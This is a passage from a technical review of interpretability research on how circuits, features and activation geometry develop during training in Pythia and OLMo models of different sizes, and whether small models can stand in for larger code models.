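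Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 950 to 3,800) at every model size that learned the task, during or just before the rise in performance. The range is fourfold, so the agreement between sizes is fairly loose, and it holds only if we measure training in steps or tokens. The heads appeared at about 13 to 50 tokens per parameter in the 160M model and 0.7 to 2.9 in the 2.8B model.

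Tigges and colleagues suggest the timing agrees because all Pythia models train on the same text, so each skill is equally useful to all of them. This explanation is the quantization model from the previous section, and it implies that the timing may not carry over to a code model trained on different data.

The heads doing each job changed during training. In the 160M model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. In the greater-than task, another head found a number and raised the score of the next one up. It lost this role late in training, and a head six layers later began doing more of this. Performance stayed steady because other heads took over. A head identified in a small model may therefore lose its role with further training, even in that model.

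The algorithm was more stable than the attention heads that carried it out. To test this, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads known to be responsible for each of the algorithm's three steps and compared the damage with that from disabling every head that could affect the same step. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, the known heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70 percent in the last step. In the first step, the larger models used a type of head that detects repeated tokens, but the 160M model did not.

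This is good evidence that models of different sizes share the main steps of this algorithm, but weaker evidence that they share all of it. The researchers worked out the steps in the 160M model and then looked for them in the larger ones, so any extra mechanism in the 2.8B model would show up only as a lower score.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for the indirect object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only six Pythia sizes fall in this range, so the lower correlations could easily be due to chance. Circuits in the 70M and 160M models also changed more abruptly from checkpoint to checkpoint than those in larger models, so the smallest models are the least convenient proxies for following circuits through training.

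The study's main weakness as evidence for proxies is that its tasks are easy. All models but the smallest ended training with about the same performance on them, whereas the abilities of code models vary greatly with size. Tigges and colleagues say harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms and show different trends. They also tested only one model family and used no tasks involving code.

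Circuit analysis of the 6.9B and 12B models required too much compute, so the researchers tested only their behaviour. On the indirect object task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same rate as the 160M model. Someone who had tested only the models up to 2.8B would not have expected this. Without circuit analysis of the two largest models, it isn't clear whether they learned the same algorithm more slowly or a different one.

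### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Circuit analysis requires a task, but most of what a model represents can't be conveniently tested with one. A crosscoder avoids this limitation by finding features that recur across checkpoints, whatever their function.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, using activations from a middle layer. For each token *x*, the crosscoder combines the activations *a_c*(*x*) from every checkpoint *c* into one list of feature strengths, *f*(*x*). It then uses that list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations separately:

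*f*(*x*) = σ(Σ_c *E_c* *a_c*(*x*) + *b*)

*â_c*(*x*) = *D_c* *f*(*x*) + *b_c*

The function σ sets weak features to zero, so only a few are active at once. Each checkpoint has its own matrices *E_c* and *D_c*, but all checkpoints share the list *f*(*x*), so feature 500 is the same feature at step 1,000 and at step 100,000. This would not be true of two separately trained SAEs.

Each feature has a column in *D_c*, which gives its direction in the activations at that checkpoint. Training penalises long columns, so a feature's column shrinks at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. Suppose one feature responds to variables that a program has reassigned. If its column is close to zero at step 1,000 and long at step 20,000, the feature formed in between.

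To check that column length is a fair measure, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to detect when features were active. Probe error fell as the column got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### Two phases at 160M and 6.9B

At both sizes, most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random network before training, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

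In the 160M model, most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and then turned more slowly. Most of the features that formed during training also lasted, staying above a minimum strength in over 60 percent of the checkpoints. Even a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never faded would be in only 66 percent of them, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

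The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that both models mainly learned then how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase. This fits the order that Michaelov and colleagues found in the models' predictions.

It is encouraging that two models so different in size go through these phases at about the same step. But learning word frequencies is probably the part of training that depends least on model size, and a shared start does not show that later features also match. The main crosscoder for the 160M model also had 98,304 features for 768 activations (128 per activation), while the one for the 6.9B model had 32,768 for 4,096 (8 per activation). Because of this difference, the number of features can't be compared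 between the two models, though the shape of the curves can.

Features that peaked later in training tended to be somewhat more complex. When a language model rated 100 features of the 160M model for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each feature's peak, so timing and complexity share only about a tenth of their variation. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen once, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

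Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads, which support the same kind of copying, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, or around step 1,000. The two results may be compatible, because a head can start copying in a general way long before the model has separate features for particular kinds of repeated text. Researchers who say when a model learns induction therefore have to specify whether they mean heads or features. Two studies of models of different sizes can seem to disagree only because one measured heads and the other measured features.

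Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour, but only in the 160M model. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance on agreement, induction and indirect object tasks, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk". Three of the features were each the most important at different points in training, much as heads replaced each other in the circuits above.

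### A sudden jump between two sizes

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) give a very different picture in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B, using exam questions from academic subjects, and labelled its features with topics such as Newton's laws or economic growth. They then rotated each smaller model's activations to match the 12B model's as closely as possible and checked which features were active.

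Fewer than 5 percent of the labelled concepts were active in models below 200M parameters, compared with about 95 percent at 410M. If the smaller models really lacked nearly all of these concepts, a 160M model would be useless as a proxy for studying them, while a 410M model would be almost as good as the 12B one.

The method can't show that, because the SAE only detects concepts as the final 12B model represents them. If a 160M model represented economic growth along a direction that the rotation didn't align with the 12B model's, the concept would count as missing. The results over time have the same problem, because the SAE was trained on the 12B model's final checkpoint. Fewer than 3 percent of concepts were active in that model during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99 percent were by the end, but this curve measures how closely each checkpoint resembles the final one.

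The share of active concepts also fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features. If so, a concept could have stayed in the model throughout while its representation changed. A crosscoder trained on the 160M and 410M models together would test the jump better, because it would not measure one model against features taken from the other.

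### When the output layer lags behind

A model can also represent something before it is able to express it. The last step in a language model is the readout, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The score for token *v* is the product of the final activations *h* and that token's row *w_v*. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ(*h* · *w_v*) = Δ*h* · *w_v* + *h* · Δ*w_v* + Δ*h* · Δ*w_v*

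The first term comes from the model's activations, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. A test of the output alone cannot separate them.

*Learning to Read Out* gives an example in which Pythia 1B at step 1,000 wrongly favours "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the final checkpoint's readout replaces the current one, the same activations favour "are". In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a probe classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance.

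To find out when the readout changes most, the study trained crosscoders on the rows of the readout instead of on activations. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the biggest reorganisation came between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. During roughly the same period, the rows of the 160M model came to reflect word categories such as animals. By step 1,000, a probe could identify all 35 categories tested.

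The readout's timing seems to carry over between Pythia sizes, but not to another model family. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change came between 1 and 3 percent of the way through the first training stage, or roughly 40 to 120 billion tokens, compared with 1 to 3 billion in Pythia. The OLMo figure is uncertain because the peak was not clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.12).

The three Pythia models also differed in how individual readout features developed. In the 160M and 1B models, some features faded early, some lasted and some appeared late, while nearly all features in the 6.9B model lasted. These results depend partly on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. Leaving out those before step 256 reduced the share of early-fading features in the 1B model from 24 percent to 0.02 percent.

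The study then trained four 31M models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. Raising the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier and made the model's answers agree with its activations sooner, but hardly affected the final loss. Two models can therefore reach an emergence point at different times because of their readouts, even if the underlying representation formed at the same time. This could matter more for small proxies, since the readout holds about 42 percent of the parameters at 31M but only about 10 percent in Pythia 1B. Each of the four models was trained only once, and nobody has repeated the experiment at a larger size.

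*Learning to Read Out* notes that Tigges and colleagues calculated some of their head scores, including those for name-mover heads, through the readout, and the period in which the name-mover heads appeared, from about step 950, overlaps with the readout's reorganisation. Some of the agreement in timing between model sizes may therefore come from the readout. The evidence that the algorithm is stable is more reliable because it includes many later checkpoints.

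The lag is probably a minor problem for most programming abilities because it disappears early in training. A model is unlikely to follow variable assignments, for example, within its first few billion tokens.

### Change after accuracy levels off

Conversely, a representation can keep changing after the model has mastered the task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject-verb agreement in three models of about 1B parameters: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed steady until the end of training at 286 billion.

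OLMo's accuracy on a test of agreement had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. The test therefore would not reveal the changes during nearly 99 percent of the run. BLOOM showed the same pattern after 55 billion tokens, though its activations changed only slightly.

To see what was changing, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on groups of two or three checkpoints. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb would drop if they set a feature to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total across all three to get the feature's relative importance at that checkpoint.

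In Pythia, a feature for words ending in "-ists" scored 0.45 at 1 billion tokens, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 286 billion. At the same points, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0, 0.18 and 0.82. The model's features seem to have shifted from word endings to broader categories during training.

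These are selected examples, and not all of them cleanly fit the pattern. A feature for "man" mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. The study can't show whether larger models make the same change, since all three models are about the same size. It does show that a proxy and a target with equal accuracy on a test could be relying on different features simply because one is further along in training.

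Similarly, a probe's accuracy can stay the same while its scores become more robust to noise. Suppose a probe gives each program a score that is positive if `b` holds 3 and negative if it holds 7. At one checkpoint the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and at a later one they are 5 and −5. The probe is 100 percent accurate both times. But if we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, the probe misclassifies about 31 percent of programs at the first checkpoint and almost none at the second.

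*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) turned this idea into a measurement by adding increasing noise to a model's activations and recording how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60 percent. The main test used pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In OLMo 2 1B, probe accuracy reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and stayed flat until step 36,000, the last checkpoint in the series.

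The measured tolerance for noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period, mostly because the overall size of the activations changed. When Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for that size, the tolerance changed little, going from 13.8 to 15.0. In OLMo 3 7B, the unadjusted figure rose over training, but without the same adjustment this isn't evidence that the larger model developed differently.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better support for the measure. Reblitz-Richardson took an early checkpoint of the 1B model and trained it further on stories, simple moral statements, or unrelated text. Probe accuracy was 74 or 75 percent in all three cases. Even after the adjustment for scale, the model trained on moral statements tolerated less noise (1.37) than the models trained on stories (1.75) or unrelated text (1.87). The interval for the difference from stories only just excluded zero.

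So probe accuracy can hide real differences, though this study gives little evidence that it hid much during pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues' results are more convincing on that point because they compared the directions of activations, which don't depend on the activations' size. The possibility of hidden differences is still a reason to be careful with the PolyPythias probe curves in the previous section, which can't show whether the models were still developing alike after the curves levelled off.

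The same study offers a way to test what a probe has learned. Some of its sentence pairs depend on context, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of these sentences and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. The probe was 85 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent for a classifier that used only the presence of words. For code, a researcher could train a probe on programs that copy values with `b = a` and test it on programs that pass them to a function. A probe that had only learned to recognise particular tokens would probably fail on the second set.

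### How much of a representation the model uses

Activations also contain a lot that has little effect on the model's predictions. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026) measured this at eight checkpoints in each of seven models, including Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M and OLMo 1B. They split the activations into components, chose which to keep, and put the reduced activations back into the model to see whether its predictions changed.

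The answer depended heavily on what they were trying to preserve. To reproduce the activations themselves, they had to keep 73 percent of the components. To preserve the predictions, 6.6 percent was enough, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Those reduced activations were almost as far from the originals as if the researchers had replaced every activation with its average. (These figures are medians across the models.)

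This matters when comparing models of different sizes because a method that treats all variation in the activations equally, as an SAE largely does, may mostly describe variation that the model hardly uses. How similar two models look under such a method may therefore not show whether they use the same information.

Reducing the activations disturbed the predictions of Pythia 410M less than those of Pythia 70M in 93 percent of matched comparisons. In 79 percent, the larger model also needed a smaller share of its components, although it had about twice as many. In the circuit study, the 70M model was the only one that failed to learn the indirect object task. These results suggest that 70M is too small to be a good proxy for much beyond the simplest representations, though Bernas and colleagues tested only one training run per model.

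Despite its title, the study does not identify when each concept becomes sufficient, and it did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. The reductions disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia and OLMo models, but less in one of the other models, EuroBERT 210M, which learns by filling in missing words. A pattern that holds across Pythia sizes may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

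### The missing evidence from code models

None of these studies covers code. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no study that follows features or circuits for code through a model's training checkpoints. The search excluded older work and may have missed newer papers, but direct evidence is at least hard to find.

The closest substitutes are the studies by Jin and Rinard and by Wu and colleagues, but each used a single small model trained on artificial programs. The 91-task study took some of its function vectors from Crystal, but none of those were for programming tasks. A later section covers circuits for code that researchers have found in finished models, but that work doesn't show how the circuits formed.

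For now, the claim that small and large code models develop the same circuits rests on analogy with English. The analogy is reasonable for general-purpose parts such as induction heads, which a model can use on any text with repetition. It is much weaker for following assignments. The indirect object task only requires choosing between two names, while the four-line program requires following two assignments and ignoring a later one. Models of different sizes could more easily learn different solutions to the harder task, and a small model may not learn one at all.

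Some of this is also hard to study with the available checkpoints. OpenCoder's first public checkpoints come after 4.2 billion training tokens for the 1.5B model and 8.4 billion for the 8B model. If OpenCoder developed on anything like Pythia's schedule, its induction heads had formed and its readout had reorganised by then. Crystal's checkpoints are about 9 or 10 billion tokens apart on average, which is longer than the whole period in which name-mover heads appeared in Pythia.

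Later developments should still be visible, and they are probably the ones that matter most for code. A researcher could write pairs of short programs that differ in one assignment, find the circuit for each pair at several OpenCoder checkpoints, and test whether the steps found in the 1.5B model also account for the 8B model's answers. Finding the same steps in both models would be more informative than finding a difference, because the steps would have appeared despite the differences in size and data. Pythia's frequent early checkpoints could cover early training, if its models can do the task.

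## The shape of the representation space as training proceeds

Besides studying individual circuits and features, researchers can measure the overall shape of a model's activations, such as how many directions they spread over. This requires only a few thousand passages of text, with no task or labels, so it is easy to repeat at every checkpoint of several models. But the shape reveals little about content, since two models could spread their activations over equally many directions and still represent quite different things.

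### Effective rank

Suppose a researcher collects a model's activations for many inputs in a matrix with one row per input. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary and gives each a singular value σ_k, which is large if the rows vary a lot in that direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives its share, *p_k*, and effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

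*p_k* = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k *p_k* ln *p_k*)

If a matrix has singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 2.56. If only one value is above zero, the effective rank is 1.

Researchers use the name "effective rank" for several quantities. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calculates the shares from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring increases the largest direction's share, so the second example would have an effective rank of 1.33 instead of 2.56. Other studies apply the formula to a model's weights instead of its activations. Figures from different papers are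 therefore not comparable.

Effective rank also can't exceed the number of activations per token, so researchers comparing models of different sizes have to look at the shape of the curve over training or at effective rank as a fraction of its maximum.

### Warm-up, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models on 15,000 passages of web text, and recorded the last layer's activations at the last token. The loss fell steadily, while the effective rank of the activations changed in three phases. It dropped sharply in the warm-up phase, at the very start of training, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak. It then grew two- to threefold in the expansion phase, and shrank again in the compression phase as the strongest directions took up more of the variation.

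All three phases appeared in Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters and in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. However, Li and colleagues examined how the Pythia phases relate to behaviour only in models with at least 1B parameters. In those models, the output probabilities matched the frequencies of short word sequences most closely towards the end of expansion, while accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions rose mostly during compression.

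A compressed representation can still hold useful information outside its few strongest directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia 1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 83.8 percent to 22.5 percent, roughly chance. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 84.9 percent.

To find out why the phases occur, Li and colleagues built a tiny linear classifier with fewer activations than classes, where some classes are much more common than others. The network first learns to separate the common classes, and its activations spread out as its predictions for them become more confident. It then has to represent the rare classes too, but it has no spare directions left, so it mostly reuses the strongest ones and effective rank falls. The compression phase disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the network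 had about as many activations as classes.

Real language models of every size meet both conditions. Pythia models predict one of about 50,000 tokens, some far more common than others, from at most 5,120 activations. The shared phases may therefore reflect the training objective more than anything specific the models learn. Code models should go through them too, since brackets and line breaks are very common in code and most names are rare, but Li and colleagues tested only text.

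Models of different sizes are most alike in the warm-up phase. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examined this phase in Pythia models with 14M, 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters. Each model generated eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions. Before training, the activations at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.65, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Within a few training steps, the similarity was above 0.9 at every size, and the models often just repeated a line break. OLMo 2 7B went through the same phase, with a similarity of 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Billa's much smaller models had a similar early collapse.

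In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the same paper traced the collapse to attention. Starting a new model with the attention weights of a trained one largely prevented the collapse. The finding that models differing in size by a factor of 200 start out alike is useful, but at that stage they answer every question with line breaks and have learned almost nothing about programs.

### Small Pythia models get worse

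The agreement seems to last for some time after warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between their probes' directions at consecutive checkpoints. At all five sizes from 14M to 410M, the angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

Performance followed a less reassuring course. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on several benchmarks dropped at every size except 410M, most of all in the smallest models. Researchers call this late decline saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that even the loss on Pythia's own training data rose late in training in models of up to 410M. For the 160M model, they compared the checkpoint with the lowest loss to the final one:

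| Pythia 160M | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| SciQ, science questions | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Godey and colleagues attribute the problem to the readout. Pythia 160M has 768 activations, so its scores can only be combinations of 768 directions, and natural text seems to need more. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. To find out when it matters, they froze the activations of several larger models and trained new readouts of limited rank on them. For every model, predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000. Pythia 410M has a width of 1,024, and the Pythia models from 1B upwards have widths of at least 2,048.

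The geometry of the small models also changed abruptly at about the time their performance fell. The readout's singular values had been growing more equal until one suddenly became much larger than the rest. In models with 160M parameters or fewer, the last layer's activations came to point in nearly the same direction.

The bottleneck explains why a narrow model can't become as good as a wide one, but it doesn't fully explain why the narrow model gets worse, since its performance could level off instead. The final checkpoint of a small Pythia model is a poor choice for a proxy study because the model has declined by then, while the larger Pythia models did not.

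Size may not be the only reason the larger models avoided the decline. By step 10,000, Pythia 160M has trained on about 131 tokens per parameter, while the 12B model finishes training at 25. The 12B run is therefore too short to show whether that model would decline after as much data for its size. This matters for code models, which often train for much longer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond even Pythia 160M.

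### How soon the layers settle

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured how early each layer of a model comes to resemble its final state. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. If *A* and *B* are the activations at two checkpoints, after subtracting their averages, then

CKA(*A*, *B*) = ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖)

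where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

A fifth of the way through training, the average similarity to the final checkpoint was about 0.8 for the MLPs of Pythia 2.8B and 0.7 for its attention layers. In the 70M and 160M models, it was around 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size, but later layers followed much sooner in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The gap is even wider when training is measured in tokens per parameter, since a fifth of training is 21 tokens per parameter for the 2.8B model and 375 for the 160M model.

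Diehl Martinez and colleagues then calculated the effective rank of the weights that produce each layer's output, as a share of the maximum. This share levelled off early in large models and kept falling in small ones. Within a model, attention layers with high effective rank also tended to settle early, with a correlation of 1.00 at 70M and 0.73 at 2.8B. A perfect correlation is easier to get at 70M because Pythia 70M has only six layers and the researchers reduced both measures to a yes or no. For MLP weights, the correlation fell from 0.63 at 70M to 0.11 at 2.8B. The researchers report only a correlation and did not test whether raising effective rank makes layers settle sooner.

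Using the final checkpoint as the standard can also mislead. If a small model's activations collapse late in training, all its earlier checkpoints will look unlike the final one, even if they were stable for a long time. Slow settling and saturation could then be partly the same event. Van der Wal and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints instead and found similar curves at every size, but they measured only the directions used by probes and tested no model larger than 410M.

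### What a model keeps from its input

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, treat training as a kind of compression in which a model should discard whatever doesn't help it predict the text that follows. They estimate how much a model's activations reveal about the preceding text, *I*(*X*; *Z*), and about the following text, *I*(*Y*; *Z*). They then take the ratio:

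optimality = *I*(*Y*; *Z*) / *I*(*X*; *Z*)

A model with values of 0.27 for the following text and 0.30 for the preceding text would score 0.9. A score of 1, the upper bound, means that everything the model keeps about its input is useful for prediction.

On 10,000 samples of web text, OLMo 2 7B and 32B first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about their input and approached the bound. OLMo 2 1B went through only the first stage. Its score oscillated, and the model gradually moved away from the bound. It also kept more information about individual tokens and less about their context than the larger models.

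This does not necessarily contradict the compression phase that Li and colleagues found in OLMo 2 1B, because the two papers measure compression differently. Li and colleagues measured how the last layer's activations spread out, while Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in the activations, averaged over all layers. A model can concentrate its activations in fewer directions without discarding the information it should discard.

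Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7B struggle to compress, but they tested no OLMo 2 model between 1B and 7B, so the change could come anywhere in that range. The change may also depend on the length of training. The 1B model trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 560 for the 7B model and 190 for the 32B. Measured in tokens per parameter, the 7B model's whole run corresponds to the first seventh of the 1B model's.

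Conklin and colleagues also estimated the information from sequences of at most four tokens. Like the n-gram phases, their measure therefore can't show whether a model follows the assignments in the four-line program.

### A size threshold that did not survive revision

Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, made the most specific claim about size. In the version listed for ICML 2026, Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activations align more with the directions the readout uses than with random directions. The late layers progressively lost this alignment during training in models with a width of 1,024 or less, but kept it in models with a width of 2,048 or more. Among the Pythia models, the dividing line would fall between 410M and 1B.

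The same preprint record now holds a paper with a different title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), dated 4 November 2026. Xu asks which changes to a model's final activations most affect its predictions.

| | ICML 2026 listing | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | seven Pythia models and three from other families | seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models |
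| Stage of training | followed through training | finished models only |
| Part of the model | layers throughout the model | final activations |
| Difference between small and large models | narrow models lose alignment in late layers, wide ones keep it | no such claim |

Suppose a model gives 3 and 5 equal probability in the four-line program. Raising the score of 3 slightly and lowering that of 5 by the same amount makes 3 the top prediction. Making the same change to the scores of two unlikely words moves the scores just as far but barely affects the prediction. Xu found that the directions the readout amplifies least are often those that separate the leading candidates. Changes along them moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, yet altered the prediction several times as much on average.

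The size claim is therefore absent from the current version. The new paper uses no intermediate checkpoints, so it can't support the claim, though Xu does not report that the claim was wrong. The new result also weakens the premise behind the original method, stated in the first version's abstract, that "distances, not activations, carry meaning". It shows that distances can miss differences that change a prediction. Xu notes that this could affect linear CKA, the measure that Diehl Martinez and colleagues used, but did not test it.

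Other evidence also raises doubts about the threshold. OLMo 2 1B has a width of 2,048, which would put it among the models that keep their alignment, yet Conklin and colleagues found that it drifted away from their bound. The two measures differ, so this doesn't refute Xu's original claim, but researchers shouldn't assume that a proxy with a width of 2,048 will develop like a larger model. The threshold remains a hypothesis until someone repeats the analysis across checkpoints.

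### Geometry and training settings

Some of these differences may come more from training choices than from model size. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4M to 75M parameters, excluding embeddings. They varied the batch size (the amount of text per training step), the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights), the learning rate and the number of training tokens. They then measured the effective rank of the readout.

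Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, although the smallest models had a lower loss with weak weight decay. Effective rank could differ widely between models with nearly the same loss, ranging from about 40 to 80 percent of its maximum among the 28M models with a loss near 5.

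Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether small models have to saturate. They trained a 14M model that matched Pythia 14M except that its attention layers came before the MLPs instead of running alongside them. Pythia 14M's loss rose towards the end of training as the effective rank of its readout fell sharply. The new model showed neither change. They trained another 14M model on less data with smaller batches. Its effective rank ended up much lower, but its loss still did not rise.

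This is strong evidence that the softmax bottleneck is not sufficient to cause saturation, since the matched model had the same narrow readout and trained for just as long. The decline of small Pythia models may therefore be partly due to Pythia itself. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the attention design but did not establish the cause. They tested saturation only at 14M, so a similar comparison at 160M or 410M would be valuable.

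The objection applies less strongly to the three phases. Li and colleagues observed them within single training runs, where batch size is constant, and Pythia models of every size use the same one. They also measured activations, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the final activations varied much less with training settings than that of the readout. However, the learning rate changes during a run, and Li and colleagues' warm-up phase coincides with its initial rise.

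Comparisons between model sizes are more easily confounded by differences in training settings. Larger Pythia models use lower learning rates, which could help explain why their layers settle sooner, although wider networks also need lower rates to change their activations at the same speed. The OLMo 2 models that Conklin and colleagues compared differ in both batch size and learning rate. A comparison of the two OpenCoder models would have the same problem, because the 8B model trained on twice as many tokens per step. If its readout had a higher effective rank, the larger batches alone might be the cause.

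### Axes shared between training runs

Rotating the whole set of activations changes neither effective rank nor CKA, so these measures can't show which information each activation carries. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied individual activations in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Each of the 768 activations in Pythia 160M is one axis of its representation space, and there is no obvious reason why axis 12 should respond to the same inputs as any particular axis in another model.

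To test this, de Varda and colleagues ran models on 627 English sentences and matched each axis in one model to the most similar axis in the other. They then measured the correlation between matched axes on held-out sentences. They repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's activations, which mixes the axes but preserves all distances. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlations.

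Randomly rotating the axes lowered the correlation between models slightly but consistently. Across 12 comparisons between Pythia 160M and other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Two 160M models that differed only in their random seed scored 0.30 with their original axes. A rotation fitted to make the axes match gave a much higher correlation than the original axes.

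They also followed pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at five sizes, from 14M to 410M, over 29 checkpoints. The original axes' average advantage over rotated ones was 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. The advantage grew at every size, mostly after about step 30,000.

So although late training drives models apart in other ways, it makes separate runs slightly more alike in this respect, even at sizes where Pythia models saturate. But both models in each of these pairs were the same size, so the result doesn't show that the axes of a 70M model come to match those of a 410M one. The effect is also far too small for a researcher who finds a variable's value on one axis of a proxy to expect it on a corresponding axis of the target.

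### Which checkpoints to use, and the evidence on code

For Pythia models below 1B, checkpoints between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 are probably the safest to generalise from. Earlier checkpoints mostly reflect the collapse that every model goes through, and later ones may reflect saturation. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that narrow networks match wide ones early in training and then fall behind.

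Step 10,000 may be too early to study much of what a code model has to learn. Pythia models have seen only about 21 billion tokens by then, and little of that is code. A researcher who needs later checkpoints could use a model with at least 1B parameters, measure its loss on unseen code throughout training, and use only checkpoints from before the loss starts to rise.

None of these studies tracked the geometry of activations on code during training, but Kulkarni and colleagues used code to test their finished models. The effective rank of the readout did not reliably predict a model's loss on programming languages or its loss after further training on Python. Loss on the original training data was a good predictor of loss on programming languages, but not of loss after the Python training.

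Xu's November paper includes 1,536 correct solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Java and Python. In all ten models, the directions that the readout amplifies least had a disproportionate effect on predictions for code too. This is some evidence that this geometric property holds across model sizes and kinds of text, but the evidence comes only from finished models.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances in a tree. Across all its comparisons, model size alone was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and the results depended on the model family, the kind of prompt and the layer. In the comparison of mathematics models, the 7B model's distances were less tree-like than the smaller model's on every kind of prompt, with the largest difference on HumanEval. One might expect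 the opposite for programs, since they have a nested structure.

Measuring effective rank on programs at the public checkpoints of OpenCoder's 1.5B and 8B models would take fairly little compute. Both models have hidden states with more than 2,000 dimensions, so the bottleneck that Godey and colleagues describe should matter less than in the small Pythia models. The two OpenCoder models were trained with different batch sizes, which would make their absolute values hard to compare, but plotting effective rank over training could still show whether they go through expansion and compression in the same order.

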